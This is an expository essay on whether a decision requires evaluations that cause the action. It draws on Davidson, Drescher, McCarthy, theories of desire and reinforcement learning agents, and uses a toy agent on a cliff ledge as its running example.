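# Does a Decision Require an Evaluation That Causes the Action? Functionalist Accounts of Agency

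## The claim and the terms it uses

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. "Agent" is also used much more broadly, as when an acid is called the agent that dissolves a metal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that philosophers usually reserve the word for beings that do things intentionally. Philosophers have long disagreed about what must happen inside a being for it to act intentionally. One functionalist answer is that a system decides when it represents possible actions, evaluates them as better or worse, and acts because of those evaluations. This definition doesn't mention neurons or consciousness, so it could fit a person, a crow, and perhaps a company or a computer program. Most of the difficulty is in the requirement that the system act because of its evaluations. If a system ranks its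 options but something else causes its action, it is not obvious whether it decided anything.

### Functionalism

Functionalism is the doctrine that what makes a mental state the kind of state it is depends on its role in a system, not on what it is made of. That role consists of what tends to cause the state, what the state tends to cause, and how it relates to the system's other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with an account of pain that it acknowledges is simplistic. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, some anxiety, and wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents it. A certain kind of neural activity may play this role in humans, but a Martian with a silicon state that plays the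 same role would also be in pain.

The doctrine grew partly out of the failure of behaviourism. Logical behaviourists held that to talk about someone's mental state is just to talk about how that person is disposed to behave. But a man may believe that it is about to rain and leave his umbrella at home, because he enjoys singing in the rain. The belief produces no particular behaviour until one adds what else he believes and wants. Functionalists therefore put the other internal states into the definition. Hilary Putnam's early version did this by treating the mind as a machine that runs on instructions of the form

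$$(S_i, I_j) \rightarrow (S_k, O_l)$$

which means: in state $S_i$, on receiving input $I_j$, go into state $S_k$ and produce output $O_l$. (Putnam later preferred a version with probabilities in it.) The same input can give different outputs, depending on the state the machine is already in. It is also possible for two machines to give the same outputs to the same inputs while passing through quite different states on the way. A behaviourist has no room for a mental difference between two such machines, and a functionalist does. Without that room the question about "because" could hardly arise, since it concerns systems that do the same thing for different internal reasons.

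### Movements, actions, intentions and decisions

A movement is a change in the position of a body or a part of it. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the leg has moved but the patient has not done anything. An action is something that someone does, and on the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, it is distinguished by intentionality. Suppose a woman intentionally turns on a light and so unintentionally alerts a burglar she didn't know about. Anscombe and Davidson hold that this is one event with two descriptions, and that it counts as her action because she did it intentionally under at least one of them.

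An intention is the state of being settled on doing something. Davidson at first thought that having an intention was just having a suitable desire and belief. Most philosophers of action have since abandoned that view, largely under the influence of Michael Bratman's work on planning. A person can want cake, believe there is cake in the kitchen, and still be undecided about getting up. Something more has to settle whether they will get up, and it also has to keep the plan in place and guide their body while they carry it out.

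A decision settles what to do and produces an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele holds that deciding consists in forming an intention, usually to settle a practical question that is still open. Other philosophers describe deciding differently, but on any of these accounts someone can decide to act and then not act. For example, someone might decide tonight to leave tomorrow, then break a leg overnight and not leave. An evaluation could therefore produce the decision without the action following.

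### The standard causal theory

The classic source for the demand that something mental cause the action is Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes." *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They could accept that Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude without taking his decision to be a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that consensus, and the causal view is now so dominant that people often treat it as obvious.

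Davidson's main argument starts from the observation that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a man who is thirsty and also wants to check the oven has two good reasons to walk into the kitchen. Suppose he forgets about the oven and goes only because he is thirsty. A list of his reasons and a description of what he did would not tell us which reason he acted on, because both fit the action equally well. Davidson proposed that the reason he acted on is the one that caused him to go. Opponents could reply that this "because" is not causal, but they would then have to explain what kind it is, and Davidson thought none of them had an explanation.

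Jeff Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sets the resulting theory out as a conditional. If a person does A intentionally, then there is some feature F such that

1. the person has a pro-attitude (a desire, a sense of duty, a liking) toward actions with feature F,
2. the person believes that doing A has feature F, and
3. this attitude and this belief cause the person to do A.

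Davidson gave conditions that every intentional action must meet, but he did not claim that meeting them is enough to make something an intentional action. Speaks points out that a full definition must also require that the attitude and belief cause the action "in the right way", because they can also cause a matching movement through a fluke sequence of events, which philosophers call a deviant causal chain. It is hard to say exactly what "the right way" is.

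The theory still has opponents. Some deny that explanations by reasons are causal. Others think that the agent itself causes the action, rather than any state or event in the agent, or that actions begin in acts of will that nothing causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists several authors, including Anscombe, who think that any attempt to build action out of simpler parts must fail. The functionalist view of deciding depends on the success of such an attempt, because it is a proposal about what the parts are and how they are arranged.

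The functionalist view of deciding resembles the standard theory of action. On the standard theory, a being can act intentionally if and only if it has "the right functional organization", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it: its mental states would cause the right movements in the right way. But the functionalist view of deciding also requires the agent to have a second option in mind and to rank one above the other, which Davidson's conditions do not. A woman who scratches her arm because it itches has a pro-attitude and a belief that cause the scratching, so she meets Davidson's conditions even if she never considered leaving the itch alone.

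### Two criteria, and an agent at a cliff

Two claims are easy to confuse here. Neither has an established name, so the labels are this report's own. Under the evaluation-only criterion, a system is an agent if it represents options (possible actions that it represents as ones it could take) and evaluates them, whatever then causes its behaviour. The causal criterion adds the condition that the evaluations must cause the action.

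A philosopher can offer either criterion as a necessary condition (nothing is an agent unless it meets the criterion), a sufficient condition (anything that meets it is an agent), or both. Anything that meets the causal criterion also meets the evaluation-only criterion, so a philosopher can consistently hold that evaluating options is necessary for agency and that evaluating them and acting on the result is sufficient. This position leaves open whether a system is an agent if its evaluations don't cause any action. Someone who claims that evaluation is sufficient must count that system as an agent, which contradicts the claim that causation is necessary.

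Suppose an agent on a ledge can step right to a piece of fruit, which it values at +10, or left off a cliff, which it values at −100. It compares the two values, and the comparison causes it to step right. If the values were swapped, it would step left off the cliff.

Now change the insides and keep the step.

- The agent computes both values, but they are disconnected from its legs, which go right because of a jammed motor.
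- The agent computes both values, and a second controller, which never receives them, moves the legs to the right.
- The legs follow a stored table, which lists a step for each position and has no values in it; for this position the entry is "right".

*Levels of Agency Demo* (2024) describes three toy agents that look for food on a grid. All three receive the same information: their own position and the food's. They differ in how much agency they have but can move identically, so an onlooker may not be able to tell them apart.

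| Case | Does the agent evaluate its options? | Do its evaluations cause the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Values drive the legs | Yes | Yes |
| Values disconnected | Yes | No |
| Second controller | Yes | No, if the controller is not part of the agent |
| Stored table | No | No |

If we treat each criterion as necessary and sufficient, the evaluation-only criterion admits every agent except the one with the stored table. The causal criterion admits only the original agent, though there is some doubt about excluding the second controller. All of these verdicts are less certain than they appear in the table of verdicts.

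The disconnected values are a problem for functionalists, who classify a state by its causes and effects. A +10 that could never affect what the agent does looks less like an evaluation than a stored number. On that reading, the agent fails even the evaluation-only criterion. A functionalist can reply that a state's functional role depends on what it tends to do. Pain is still pain in a patient whose paralysis prevents wincing, and a value does not obviously stop being a value when a wire snaps. But this reply is much more convincing for a wire that snapped recently than for one that was never connected. The snapped wire also shows that being an agent is different from having decided on a particular step. The agent may keep its general capacity to decide and still not have decided on a step that a jammed motor produced.

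Whether an evaluation caused the step depends on how the second controller works inside. If it is a simple timer, no evaluation played a part in the step. If it has values of its own, and those made it go right, an evaluation did cause the step, and the dispute is then about whether that evaluation was the agent's. *On Action and Integration* (2025) discusses the philosopher John Hyman's proposal that an action belongs to a human agent only when it results from the integrated working of the person's cognitive and motor systems. If we extend this to the ledge, a controller cut off from the rest of the agent's thinking would not give the agent an action of its own, however clever the controller was.

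The stored table seems the clearest case, since both criteria exclude it if we take them as necessary. But ordinary usage in computer science is broader. *Agent Design Space*, from a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a "non-planning agent" as one that does not consider the future when it "decides what to do", and an agent that looks up its next step would fit that description. There may also have been an earlier evaluation. Perhaps an engineer weighed the fruit against the cliff and then wrote "right" into the table. In that case an evaluation helped cause the step, but the engineer made it.

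Both criteria are compatible with determinism, since neither requires that the agent could have done otherwise with the same values in the same place. Someone might still object that even the original agent decides nothing, because a machine with those values could never have stepped left. Eliezer Yudkowsky took up this objection in his essay *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), and in the discussion below it he insisted that a choice that physics determines is still a choice, "just as much as a calculator is adding numbers". One commenter compared human deliberation to a child who thinks they are playing a video game that is really on autoplay. Another replied, years later, that the comparison fails because the child has no effect on the character in the game, whereas what a brain does almost always causes what the body does. The child closely resembles the agent with the disconnected values,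 and the reply relies on something like the causal criterion. A third commenter, Joseph Knecht, accepted that the right processes in the brain might be necessary for a choice but denied that they were sufficient.

### Who decides, and whose decision it is

Which things count as making decisions depends on how strict the conditions are. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, that is, to work out what would happen if it acted in different ways. The definition is meant to cover both artificial and natural agents. As it stands, it requires no effect on behaviour, so the agent with the disconnected values could qualify. Other philosophers think even the evaluation-only criterion is too strict. Elisabeth Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that starting from human intentional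 action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Some theorists cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy find a minimal kind of agency in bacteria, which regulate their exchange with their surroundings but presumably don't picture any options.

The causal criterion may also be too weak. Christian List and Philip Pettit apply a functional model of agency to groups such as companies and governments, on which a group is an agent if it has a procedure that turns its representations and motivations into actions. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) objects that an agent must also scrutinize its own ends and desires. The agent on the ledge gives fruit +10 and never examines whether fruit is worth having. If the objection is right, this agent does not decide in the full sense even when its values cause its legs to move, and the causal criterion is at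 best necessary.

We may agree that something made a decision but disagree about who or what made it. Suppose a company's board votes to sell a factory, but a clerk sells it by mistake before anyone carries out the vote. The board evaluated the options and the sale it preferred took place, but most people would hesitate to call the sale the company's decision. The difficulty arises inside a single body in alien hand syndrome, because one of the patient's hands acts purposefully against what the patient judges best.

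## Representing the options

The agent on the ledge is a version of one that the computer scientist Gary Drescher described in his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He imagined a computer program that simulates a world with a few somewhat intelligent agents. The program specifies how the world starts and how to calculate everything that happens next, so only one course of events is possible. An agent in this world stands between fruit and a cliff, works out where each step would lead, and moves toward the fruit. Drescher thinks people do more or less the same thing when they choose actions to achieve their goals.

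If he is right, an agent has to represent both its surroundings and what would happen if it did something it may never do. Most of the philosophical trouble with options comes from representing these hypothetical outcomes.

### Choice machines and rule followers

Drescher calls a system that chooses in this way a choice machine. For each action it could take, it predicts what would be the case if it took that action, then selects the action whose predicted result it prefers. A situation-action machine, such as the agent with the stored table, follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A" without making such predictions. A passage on ArtsJournal compares this to looking at a list in your wallet whenever an important decision comes up and doing what is on it without knowing why.

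A rule follower on the ledge might have the rule "if there is fruit on the right, step right", and it would move just as Drescher's agent does. But if someone puts a sheet of glass in front of the fruit, the rule still matches, so the rule follower walks into the glass. A choice machine that knows about glass would predict that stepping right no longer gets it any fruit.

McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, wrote down a very similar account in logical notation. John McCarthy was a computer scientist, and he split the mechanism that determines action into a part that computes the possible actions and their consequences and a part that picks the preferred one. With two possible actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in a situation $s$, the choice is

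$$\text{Choose}(a_1, a_2, s) = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if the agent prefers } \text{Result}(a_1, s) \text{ to } \text{Result}(a_2, s) \\ a_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\text{Result}(a, s)$ is the situation that follows if the agent does $a$ in $s$. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who can end up with either \$2 million or \$1 million and prefers any situation in which he is richer. It follows that he takes the \$2 million.

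The function Result gives a consequence for each action but doesn't specify which action the agent will take, so on its own it describes a world with several possible futures. The rule for Choose then specifies which action occurs. A deterministic mechanism can therefore contain and use a description of branching possibilities, much as a road map shows both branches of a fork even if the driver always turns right. McCarthy adds that the results an agent computes are approximate situations, not full states of the world. The agent on the ledge has to predict a fall, but it can ignore what happens to the grass.

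A system can model the world and still be a rule follower. Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents and Multi Agent Systems* (2024) reproduces textbook diagrams by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that show this. Their "model-based reflex agent" keeps track of the state of the world, including the effects of its own actions, but acts on condition-action rules. Their goal-based agent adds a component labeled "What it will be like if I do action A", which Drescher's account requires.

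It also implies that people choose less often than one might think. McCarthy points out that comparing consequences is often too slow, and that people often practise a skill to replace the comparison with an automatic reaction. In his view, you don't choose to blink when something flies at your eye, but you do make a choice when you weigh whether to push through bushes where a branch might hit your eye.

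### Why a determined outcome does not prevent a choice

One objection is that an agent that was always going to step right never chose anything. Drescher and Yudkowsky give much the same reply, that a computer really does add up a list of numbers even though the total is already determined. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) makes the same point about a motor, which really does exert force even if the laws of physics had long since determined that it would. Tom Clark's review of the book quotes this passage.

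This refutes the idea that nothing happens inside a determined agent, but it doesn't show that what happens deserves to be called a choice. Nobody thinks that adding 7 and 5 requires that the answer could have been 13, but many think that choosing to step right requires that one could have stepped left. They can agree with Drescher that the computation occurs and still say that it lacks something choices have.

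Drescher also argues that the computation is useful, because an agent that correctly anticipates the consequences of its possible actions will achieve its goals more often than one that acts at random, or one that does nothing on the grounds that the future is already determined. Someone who designed agents for his simulated world would therefore build a choice process into them. If the world were large enough for intelligent creatures to evolve, natural selection would favour the process too. This gives a good explanation of why agents consider alternatives even in a world with only one possible history.

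### What makes it true that the agent would have fallen

The agent steps right because it judges that it would fall if it went left. But it never goes left, so no actual event makes that judgment true or false.

The simplest way to read "if I go left, I will fall" is as a material conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent goes right, its judgment is therefore true, but so is "if I go left, I will find an even bigger piece of fruit." Bonanno, in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, nevertheless proposes to interpret "if I take action a, the outcome will be x" in this way. That can work as long as the agent's beliefs leave open which way it will go, because it can then believe the conditional about falling without believing the one about the fruit. Once it is certain that it will go right, it has to accept both, and neither helps it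 choose. An agent should therefore compare its options before it predicts what it will do. If it predicted first and then simply acted on the prediction, any prediction would come true, including one that it would step off the cliff.

Drescher reads the judgment as a counterfactual, a claim about what would be the case if something possibly false were true. On the standard analysis, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the possible worlds most like ours among those where its first half holds. A fairly concrete way to apply this in a simulated world is to save the program's state just before the step, overwrite "right" with "left", and let the program run on. The agent then falls. But the overwriting briefly breaks the rules of that world, since those rules led to "right". The philosopher David Lewis accepted something similar for the real world. He thought the relevant possibilities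 contain a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws. Others keep the laws intact and suppose that the world began differently. Another option is to describe the situation more coarsely, as psychology does, so that "standing on a ledge and wanting fruit" leaves many physical details unspecified.

When an agent imagines going left, the consequences it predicts depend on what it holds fixed. Wolfgang Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* gives the example of Jack, who can get to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be absurd to conclude that he should hire it because he would then be immensely rich. Schwarz argues that we reason forward from an option to its consequences and ignore what might have led the person to take it. We treat the option as an intervention from outside, although we know that choices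 have causes. An agent on a ledge that instead reasoned back to the causes of its choice would be in danger. Because it only ever steps toward good things, it would infer that if it stepped left, there would have to be something good on the left.

Drescher can't fully accept the obvious remedy of holding everything before the action fixed. He defines a predicate P that is true of a state of the universe if that state and the laws of physics imply that his right hand is up a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, P was true of the universe a billion years ago, and if he lowers it, P was false. He claims to have exactly as much choice about P as about his hand, though he doesn't claim to change or cause the past. He uses the same reasoning in Newcomb's problem, where someone has reliably predicted what you will choose. His "would be-if" relation must therefore let some facts about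 the past vary with the action while keeping the cliff's location fixed.

Drescher admitted that a fully convincing case would need a convincing theory of this relation, "which I have not presented". He mentioned formal proposals by Lewis and by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but he wasn't sure that they were right for making choices. He described the account in his book as a modified evidentialist theory. An evidentialist judges an action by what it would be evidence for. Hiring a limousine is excellent evidence of being rich, so the modified theory has to avoid treating that evidence as a reason to hire one. Clark admired the book but said that this part of the argument was not yet intuitive to him after a first reading.

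The gap matters less on the ledge than in Newcomb's problem. Drescher's agent doesn't need a theory of counterfactuals to judge what would happen if it went left. Its judgment is useful because it comes from a model that is accurate about cliffs in general. Drescher also points out that this reasoning about going left ensures that the agent doesn't go left.

### Whether the options must really be open

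Normally, someone who deliberates assumes that each option is up to them. According to one objection, if determinism is true, they are wrong about all but one option, so deliberation rests on a mistake.

A reader of the talk's transcript thought that Drescher had conceded too much here by calling the future unalterable. Let $L$ be the laws of nature, $E$ an earlier state of the universe, and $A$ the agent's action. Determinism implies

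$$\Box\big((L \land E) \rightarrow A\big)$$

which means that, necessarily, if the laws and the earlier state are such and such, the agent does $A$. It does not imply $\Box A$, that the agent necessarily does $A$. The reader is right about the logic, but the objector has an answer. Nobody has any influence over the laws or the distant past, so it seems that nobody has any influence over what follows from them either. Schwarz treats this as a real puzzle, and notes that chance doesn't obviously solve it, because we don't think of a rational choice as a random event.

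Compatibilists, who hold that determinism leaves room for free choice, usually reply that the "could" in deliberation means something more modest. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Source* (2008) attributes the feeling of freedom to not yet knowing which action one will take while one's planning procedure labels several actions as reachable. Yudkowsky would say he acts freely if he can carry out each of these actions without interference and his judgment of their consequences determines which one he takes. This condition can fail in a determined world, for example in a jail cell. It also distinguishes an agent on the ledge that would have gone left if it had valued falling more than fruit from one with a chain around its leg, which would have stayed where it was whatever it valued.

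A critic in the discussion below the essay objected that nobody had ever doubted that people have this kind of local control. The objection is fair if the question is whether people have free will in every sense that has worried philosophers. But it doesn't undermine the functionalist definition of deciding, which requires only local control.

An agent can also be wrong about an option for ordinary reasons. Schwarz imagines a doctor, Jill, who intends to give her patient drug A, unaware that someone has replaced the contents of the packet with a lethal drug. She represents giving drug A as an option, but she can't do it. Schwarz suggests that her real option is to give whatever is in the packet or, since she might have a seizure before she opens it, only to try. If he is right, the agent with the jammed motor could still choose between trying to step right and trying to step left, even though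 the choice wouldn't affect its legs. Schwarz concedes that an infallible power to "will" things sounds crazy, but he argues that this picture of agents is almost correct.

### The thermostat and its designer

A thermostat turns the heat on when the temperature drops below 72°F. In an online exchange about whether it decides to do so, one commenter proposed checking whether the causal chain behind the event involved modelling the problem and considering values. Another replied that the answer would then depend on whether the thermostat's internal structure is a model of the problem and its set-point is a value. The first commenter denied that the thermostat models anything, saying that the engineer modelled the problem and that the gauge is a physical manifestation of the engineer's model.

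The second commenter pointed out that if the engineer's modelling is part of the causal chain, then turning the heat on is the engineer's decision. But the householder chose the set-point, so the values are the householder's, and the two must have made the decision collectively. The commenter found this an odd way to talk, but not odd enough to reject the account.

When a thermostat turns on the heat at three in the morning, the householder is asleep and the engineer who designed it may be dead. The engineer decided that the heat should come on whenever the temperature falls below the set-point, and the householder separately decided that the set-point should be 72. The switching is an effect of both decisions, and explaining it doesn't require a further decision that the two made together.

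If a designer's contribution meant that the decision wasn't the thermostat's, people's decisions might not be their own either, because natural selection shaped their brains and their parents shaped their values. Yudkowsky discusses someone who runs into a burning orphanage to save a child, perhaps because they read superhero comics when they were young. He points out that events have long causal histories and no single true source. The comics' writers helped make this person someone who would run in, but they didn't make the decision, because they never pictured this fire or agonized over it.

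On this test the thermostat is quite different from the rescuer. Its engineer decided in advance what it should do whenever a room gets too cold, so the thermostat has nothing to work out. The programmer of a chess program has usually never seen the position on the board at move thirty, so the program has to compare the moves itself, and McCarthy counts such programs as choosing for that reason. The test is whether the device makes the comparison or its engineer made it beforehand. Having a designer can't be what disqualifies the thermostat, because the chess program has one too.

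Some philosophers look instead at how a system acquired its responses. Fred Dretske's criteria for agency require a system to have learned to produce its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, which excludes a factory-wired thermostat. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) notes that both of the main kinds of machine learning system meet these criteria. He thinks that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because their training is sensitive to the instrumental value of their outputs. It is harder to credit the designer with a learned response, but a system can learn a habit as well as a model, so it may learn a response without representing any options.

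The thermostat fails both the evaluation-only criterion and the causal criterion for a simpler reason, whoever designed it. Its gauge may represent the temperature, but it doesn't represent how warm the room would be if the heat stayed off, so the thermostat has no options to evaluate.

### List and Pettit's robot

List and Pettit require less of an agent. In their definition, which Dai quotes in *Beyond Personhood* (2024), an agent has states that depict how things are in its environment, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to process both so that it intervenes when the environment doesn't match the specification. Their example is a simple robot whose goal is to keep certain objects upright on a surface such as a table. Its receptors scan the table for any glass, cup or bottle that has fallen on its side. When it detects one, it rolls over to it, grasps it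 and, if all goes well, stands it up. It can do this for objects of different shapes and sizes, at different distances and in different directions.

List and Pettit count this robot as an agent. A thermostat seems to have the same features in a rudimentary form, since it has a gauge, a set-point and a switch. The robot can reach its goal in many more ways than the thermostat, which can only turn the heat on or off, but that looks like a difference of degree. Dai remarks that many AI systems seem to meet the definition immediately.

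The definition doesn't require the robot to represent more than one possible action. When a bottle has fallen over, the robot might predict the results of several grips and use the best one, in which case it has options about how to stand the bottle up. Or it might have a rule that matches each shape to a grip. It doesn't need to consider leaving the bottle on its side in either case, so it may be an agent by List and Pettit's standard without choosing anything in Drescher's sense. Dai quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor describing a view closer to Drescher's, though Taylor himself was sceptical of it. On this view, people are good planners because they can lay out the possibilities clearly and calculate the value of each.

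### How rich the representation must be

A decision requires more than one stored option. When a frog sees a fly and flicks out its tongue, McCarthy doubts that it compares catching the fly with not catching it. If it did represent both, leaving the fly alone would count as a second option. The woman who scratches an itch without considering whether to leave it alone is in the same position as the frog.

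Two compared options are enough for McCarthy. He disagrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system must be complex to have free will, and suggests that it would be interesting to design the simplest possible system that has it. The usual program for playing noughts and crosses already qualifies in his view, because it considers alternative moves. (One that merely looked up each position in a table would not.)

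But comparing options achieves little if the agent's predictions about them are fixed. Suppose an engineer programs the agent on the ledge to predict fruit if it steps right and a fall if it steps left, and someone then moves the fruit. The agent still compares the two predictions and steps right, but gets nothing. It technically satisfies Drescher's account, but it copes with change no better than a rule follower. An agent that bases its predictions on what it currently sees would do better, and it could also assess an option no one had listed for it, such as climbing down.

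McCarthy proposed an experiment to test whether apes can make predictions of this kind. The ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off that side of a shelf, and a baffle then deflects the prize to the ape or to a rival. With only one baffle, the ape might simply learn which lever position goes with which setting, so McCarthy suggested six baffles with two settings each, which gives $2^6 = 64$ combinations. If an ape trained on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, he thought we could reasonably conclude that it was following the prize in its mind from baffle to baffle. That would be good evidence but not proof, since the ape might get the right answer from some regularity in the settings without imagining the prize's path.

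McCarthy imagined looking inside a frog's brain. Suppose one area responds differently to the taste of different flies, and responds in the same way, but weakly, when the frog only sees a fly. If a frog that saw two flies activated both patterns in turn and then chose consistently by taste, McCarthy would accept that it had compared the flies.

McCarthy (2000) wrote that free will is not all-or-nothing, and there is an evolutionary reason to expect the same of the capacity to represent options. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) argues that representing the values of available actions helps an organism most when it can do many different things with very different drawbacks and benefits, in surroundings that vary in ways that matter to it. In simpler conditions, a direct trigger can be enough, and it avoids the work of producing and processing all those values. Spurrett therefore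 expects the capacity to be patchy. An animal might have detailed preferences about what it eats, but switch between foraging and its other activities without using preferences.

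## Evaluating the options

Predicting fruit on the right and a fall on the left doesn't give the agent on the ledge a reason to go either way. Another agent could make the same predictions, want to fall, and go left. The +10 and the −100 distinguish the first agent from the second, but it isn't obvious what makes these numbers evaluations. A number stored in a machine could also record the weight of the fruit or the depth of the drop.

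### Evaluation and description

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief, like a declarative sentence, is true if it matches the world, while a desire, like an imperative, is satisfied if the world comes to match it. If a bowl is empty, a man who believes there is fruit in it is mistaken, but a man who only wants there to be fruit in it is not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), there is no consensus about what this analogy literally means. One proposal is that beliefs ought to fit the world, while the world ought to fit desires. Another is that the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause the world to satisfy them. The second suits functionalists better because it mentions only causes and effects, but it already makes an effect on the world part of what a desire is.

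Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, offers a more detailed test. The paper is about experiences that feel good or bad, but it starts with what any state needs in order to evaluate something. One candidate is an input condition, which requires the state to track how good or bad the thing is. Tracking goodness means tracking some descriptive property, such as how much sugar a fruit contains, so this condition alone can't separate evaluations from descriptions. The output condition requires the state to motivate an action that amounts to being for or against the thing. An animal that evaluates a stimulus positively approaches it, and one that evaluates its current action negatively stops.

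He contrasts this with a person conditioned to turn left at a junction. Reaching the junction causes the turn, but turning left is not a way of being for or against the junction. A state can therefore cause an action without being an evaluation. The output condition also explains how the same number can be a description in one machine and an evaluation in another. For example, a shipping program might use the fruit's weight to calculate postage, while an agent might use it to determine how far to walk for the fruit.

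### Theories of desire

Philosophical accounts of evaluative states are mostly theories of desire. On the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act. A crude version of this implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. On Michael Smith's version, a creature desires an outcome if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that outcome about. Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to this too. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he thinks will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one.

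Some defenders answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions that satisfy it, and that the player's belief doesn't have the function of producing double faults. The theory may also exclude some real desires. A job applicant can want a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does, and it is hard to see which action this desire would dispose her to take.

On a second theory, to desire something is to represent it as good. This explains why judging that one should go to a meeting can be enough to get one to go. In the simplest version, the desire is the belief that the thing is good. David Lewis argued that this leads to contradictions within standard decision theory, because rational people revise their beliefs and their desires in different ways. Several philosophers have tried to reformulate the idea to escape his argument. Stampe and Graham Oddie say instead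 that a desire resembles a perception in which something appears good. Someone can believe that a visit to the dentist would be good for them without the visit appearing good to them. Rats are a problem for both versions, because they seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that they represent anything as good.

Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which rewards strengthen whatever led to them. He locates this process in the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. Carolyn Morillo studied the same system and concluded that its activity is pleasure, and that desires are episodes of pleasure. There is evidence that rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, which is a problem for Morillo's view. But Schroeder has to accept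 that a creature that could neither move nor feel might want sunny days, if it could represent them and learn in the right way.

These theories have different implications for whether the ledge agent's values count as evaluations, given that they don't affect how its legs move. If desires are dispositions to act, the values are evaluations only if the agent is still in some sense disposed to act on them. If desires instead represent things as good, the values can be evaluations whether or not they affect its movement. On Schroeder's theory, the +10 could count as an evaluation if the thought of fruit would still affect what the agent learns. The evaluation-only criterion is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a theory of evaluation.

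A functionalist can also define desire by a combination of roles instead of choosing one. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a holistic theory, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the roles people associate with desire, including its effects on action, pleasure, attention and beliefs about what is good. Proponents are usually vague about how many roles are enough.

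### Whether the definition is circular

Suppose a functionalist says that the +10 is an evaluation because it moves the legs. Then "the agent stepped right because of its evaluation" means little more than "the agent stepped right because of the state that made it step right," and the causal criterion would add nothing to the evaluation-only criterion. Morillo made a similar point about desire. She argued that desires explain actions in a non-trivial way, and so must be independent of the actions they explain.

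The account is less circular if an evaluation only has to be the kind of state that tends to drive action. Davidson's thirsty man had two desires that each tended to make him go to the kitchen, and this definition leaves open which one did. But it still settles one case by definition. Values that were never connected to anything don't count as evaluations, because they never tended to drive action.

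A better reply is to identify evaluations by marks other than their effect on movement. One such mark is that they change when the agent's needs change. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* describes Dretske's example of a rat that has learned to press a bar for food. Later the rat sees the same bar but presses it only if it is hungry. We could feed the agent on the ledge a large meal and see which of its numbers change. If the +10 drops to +1 while the numbers for the fruit's weight and position stay the same, we have some reason to call it the fruit's value to the agent. We could find this out with the wire to the legs cut, then reconnect the wire and see whether the legs follow the number. (Psychologists look for the same mark in outcome devaluation experiments, which make a food less attractive and test whether an animal still works for it.)

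Changing with a system's needs is not sufficient to make something an evaluation. The reading on a car's fuel gauge changes with the car's need for fuel, but it only describes the tank. Nothing compares the reading with an alternative, whereas the agent compares the +10 it gives one outcome with the −100 it gives another. Being compared is still an effect, so a functionalist can include it in the definition of an evaluation without requiring the evaluation to move the agent's legs.

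Someone who accepts Butlin's output condition may object that a number the agent never acts on is not an evaluation, no matter how the agent compares it with others. One could reply that states of this type motivate action in agents that work normally. Again, this reply gives more support to the case for the agent with a snapped wire than to the case for one whose values were never connected to action.

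The reply also assumes that there is a stable evaluation to find before the choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, each worth about \$4 on average, with different maximum gains and losses. People tended to choose one bet, but many would pay more to play the other. If people partly construct their preferences while they choose, the evaluation we find before a choice may not be the one that produces it.

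### Three designs from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes these distinctions easier to see because engineers know what each number is for. A reinforcement learning system receives information about its situation, takes an action, and then receives a numerical reward and information about the new situation. Engineers design it to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible over time.

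The design closest to the original agent on the ledge is a planner. Butlin describes one called R-Max, which learns one table of where each action leads and another of how much reward each situation gives. To choose an action, it works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, adds up the expected rewards, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. So although it learns the tables in advance, it computes the values of outcomes when it acts.

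A second design learns a value for each action directly and then looks these values up. In Q-learning, $Q(s,a)$ is the system's estimate of how much reward will follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The system isn't told the correct value. It corrects its estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $R$ is the reward it just received, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $Q(s', a')$ is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. A system called DQN used this method to play Atari games about as well as people do, with only the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score to learn from.

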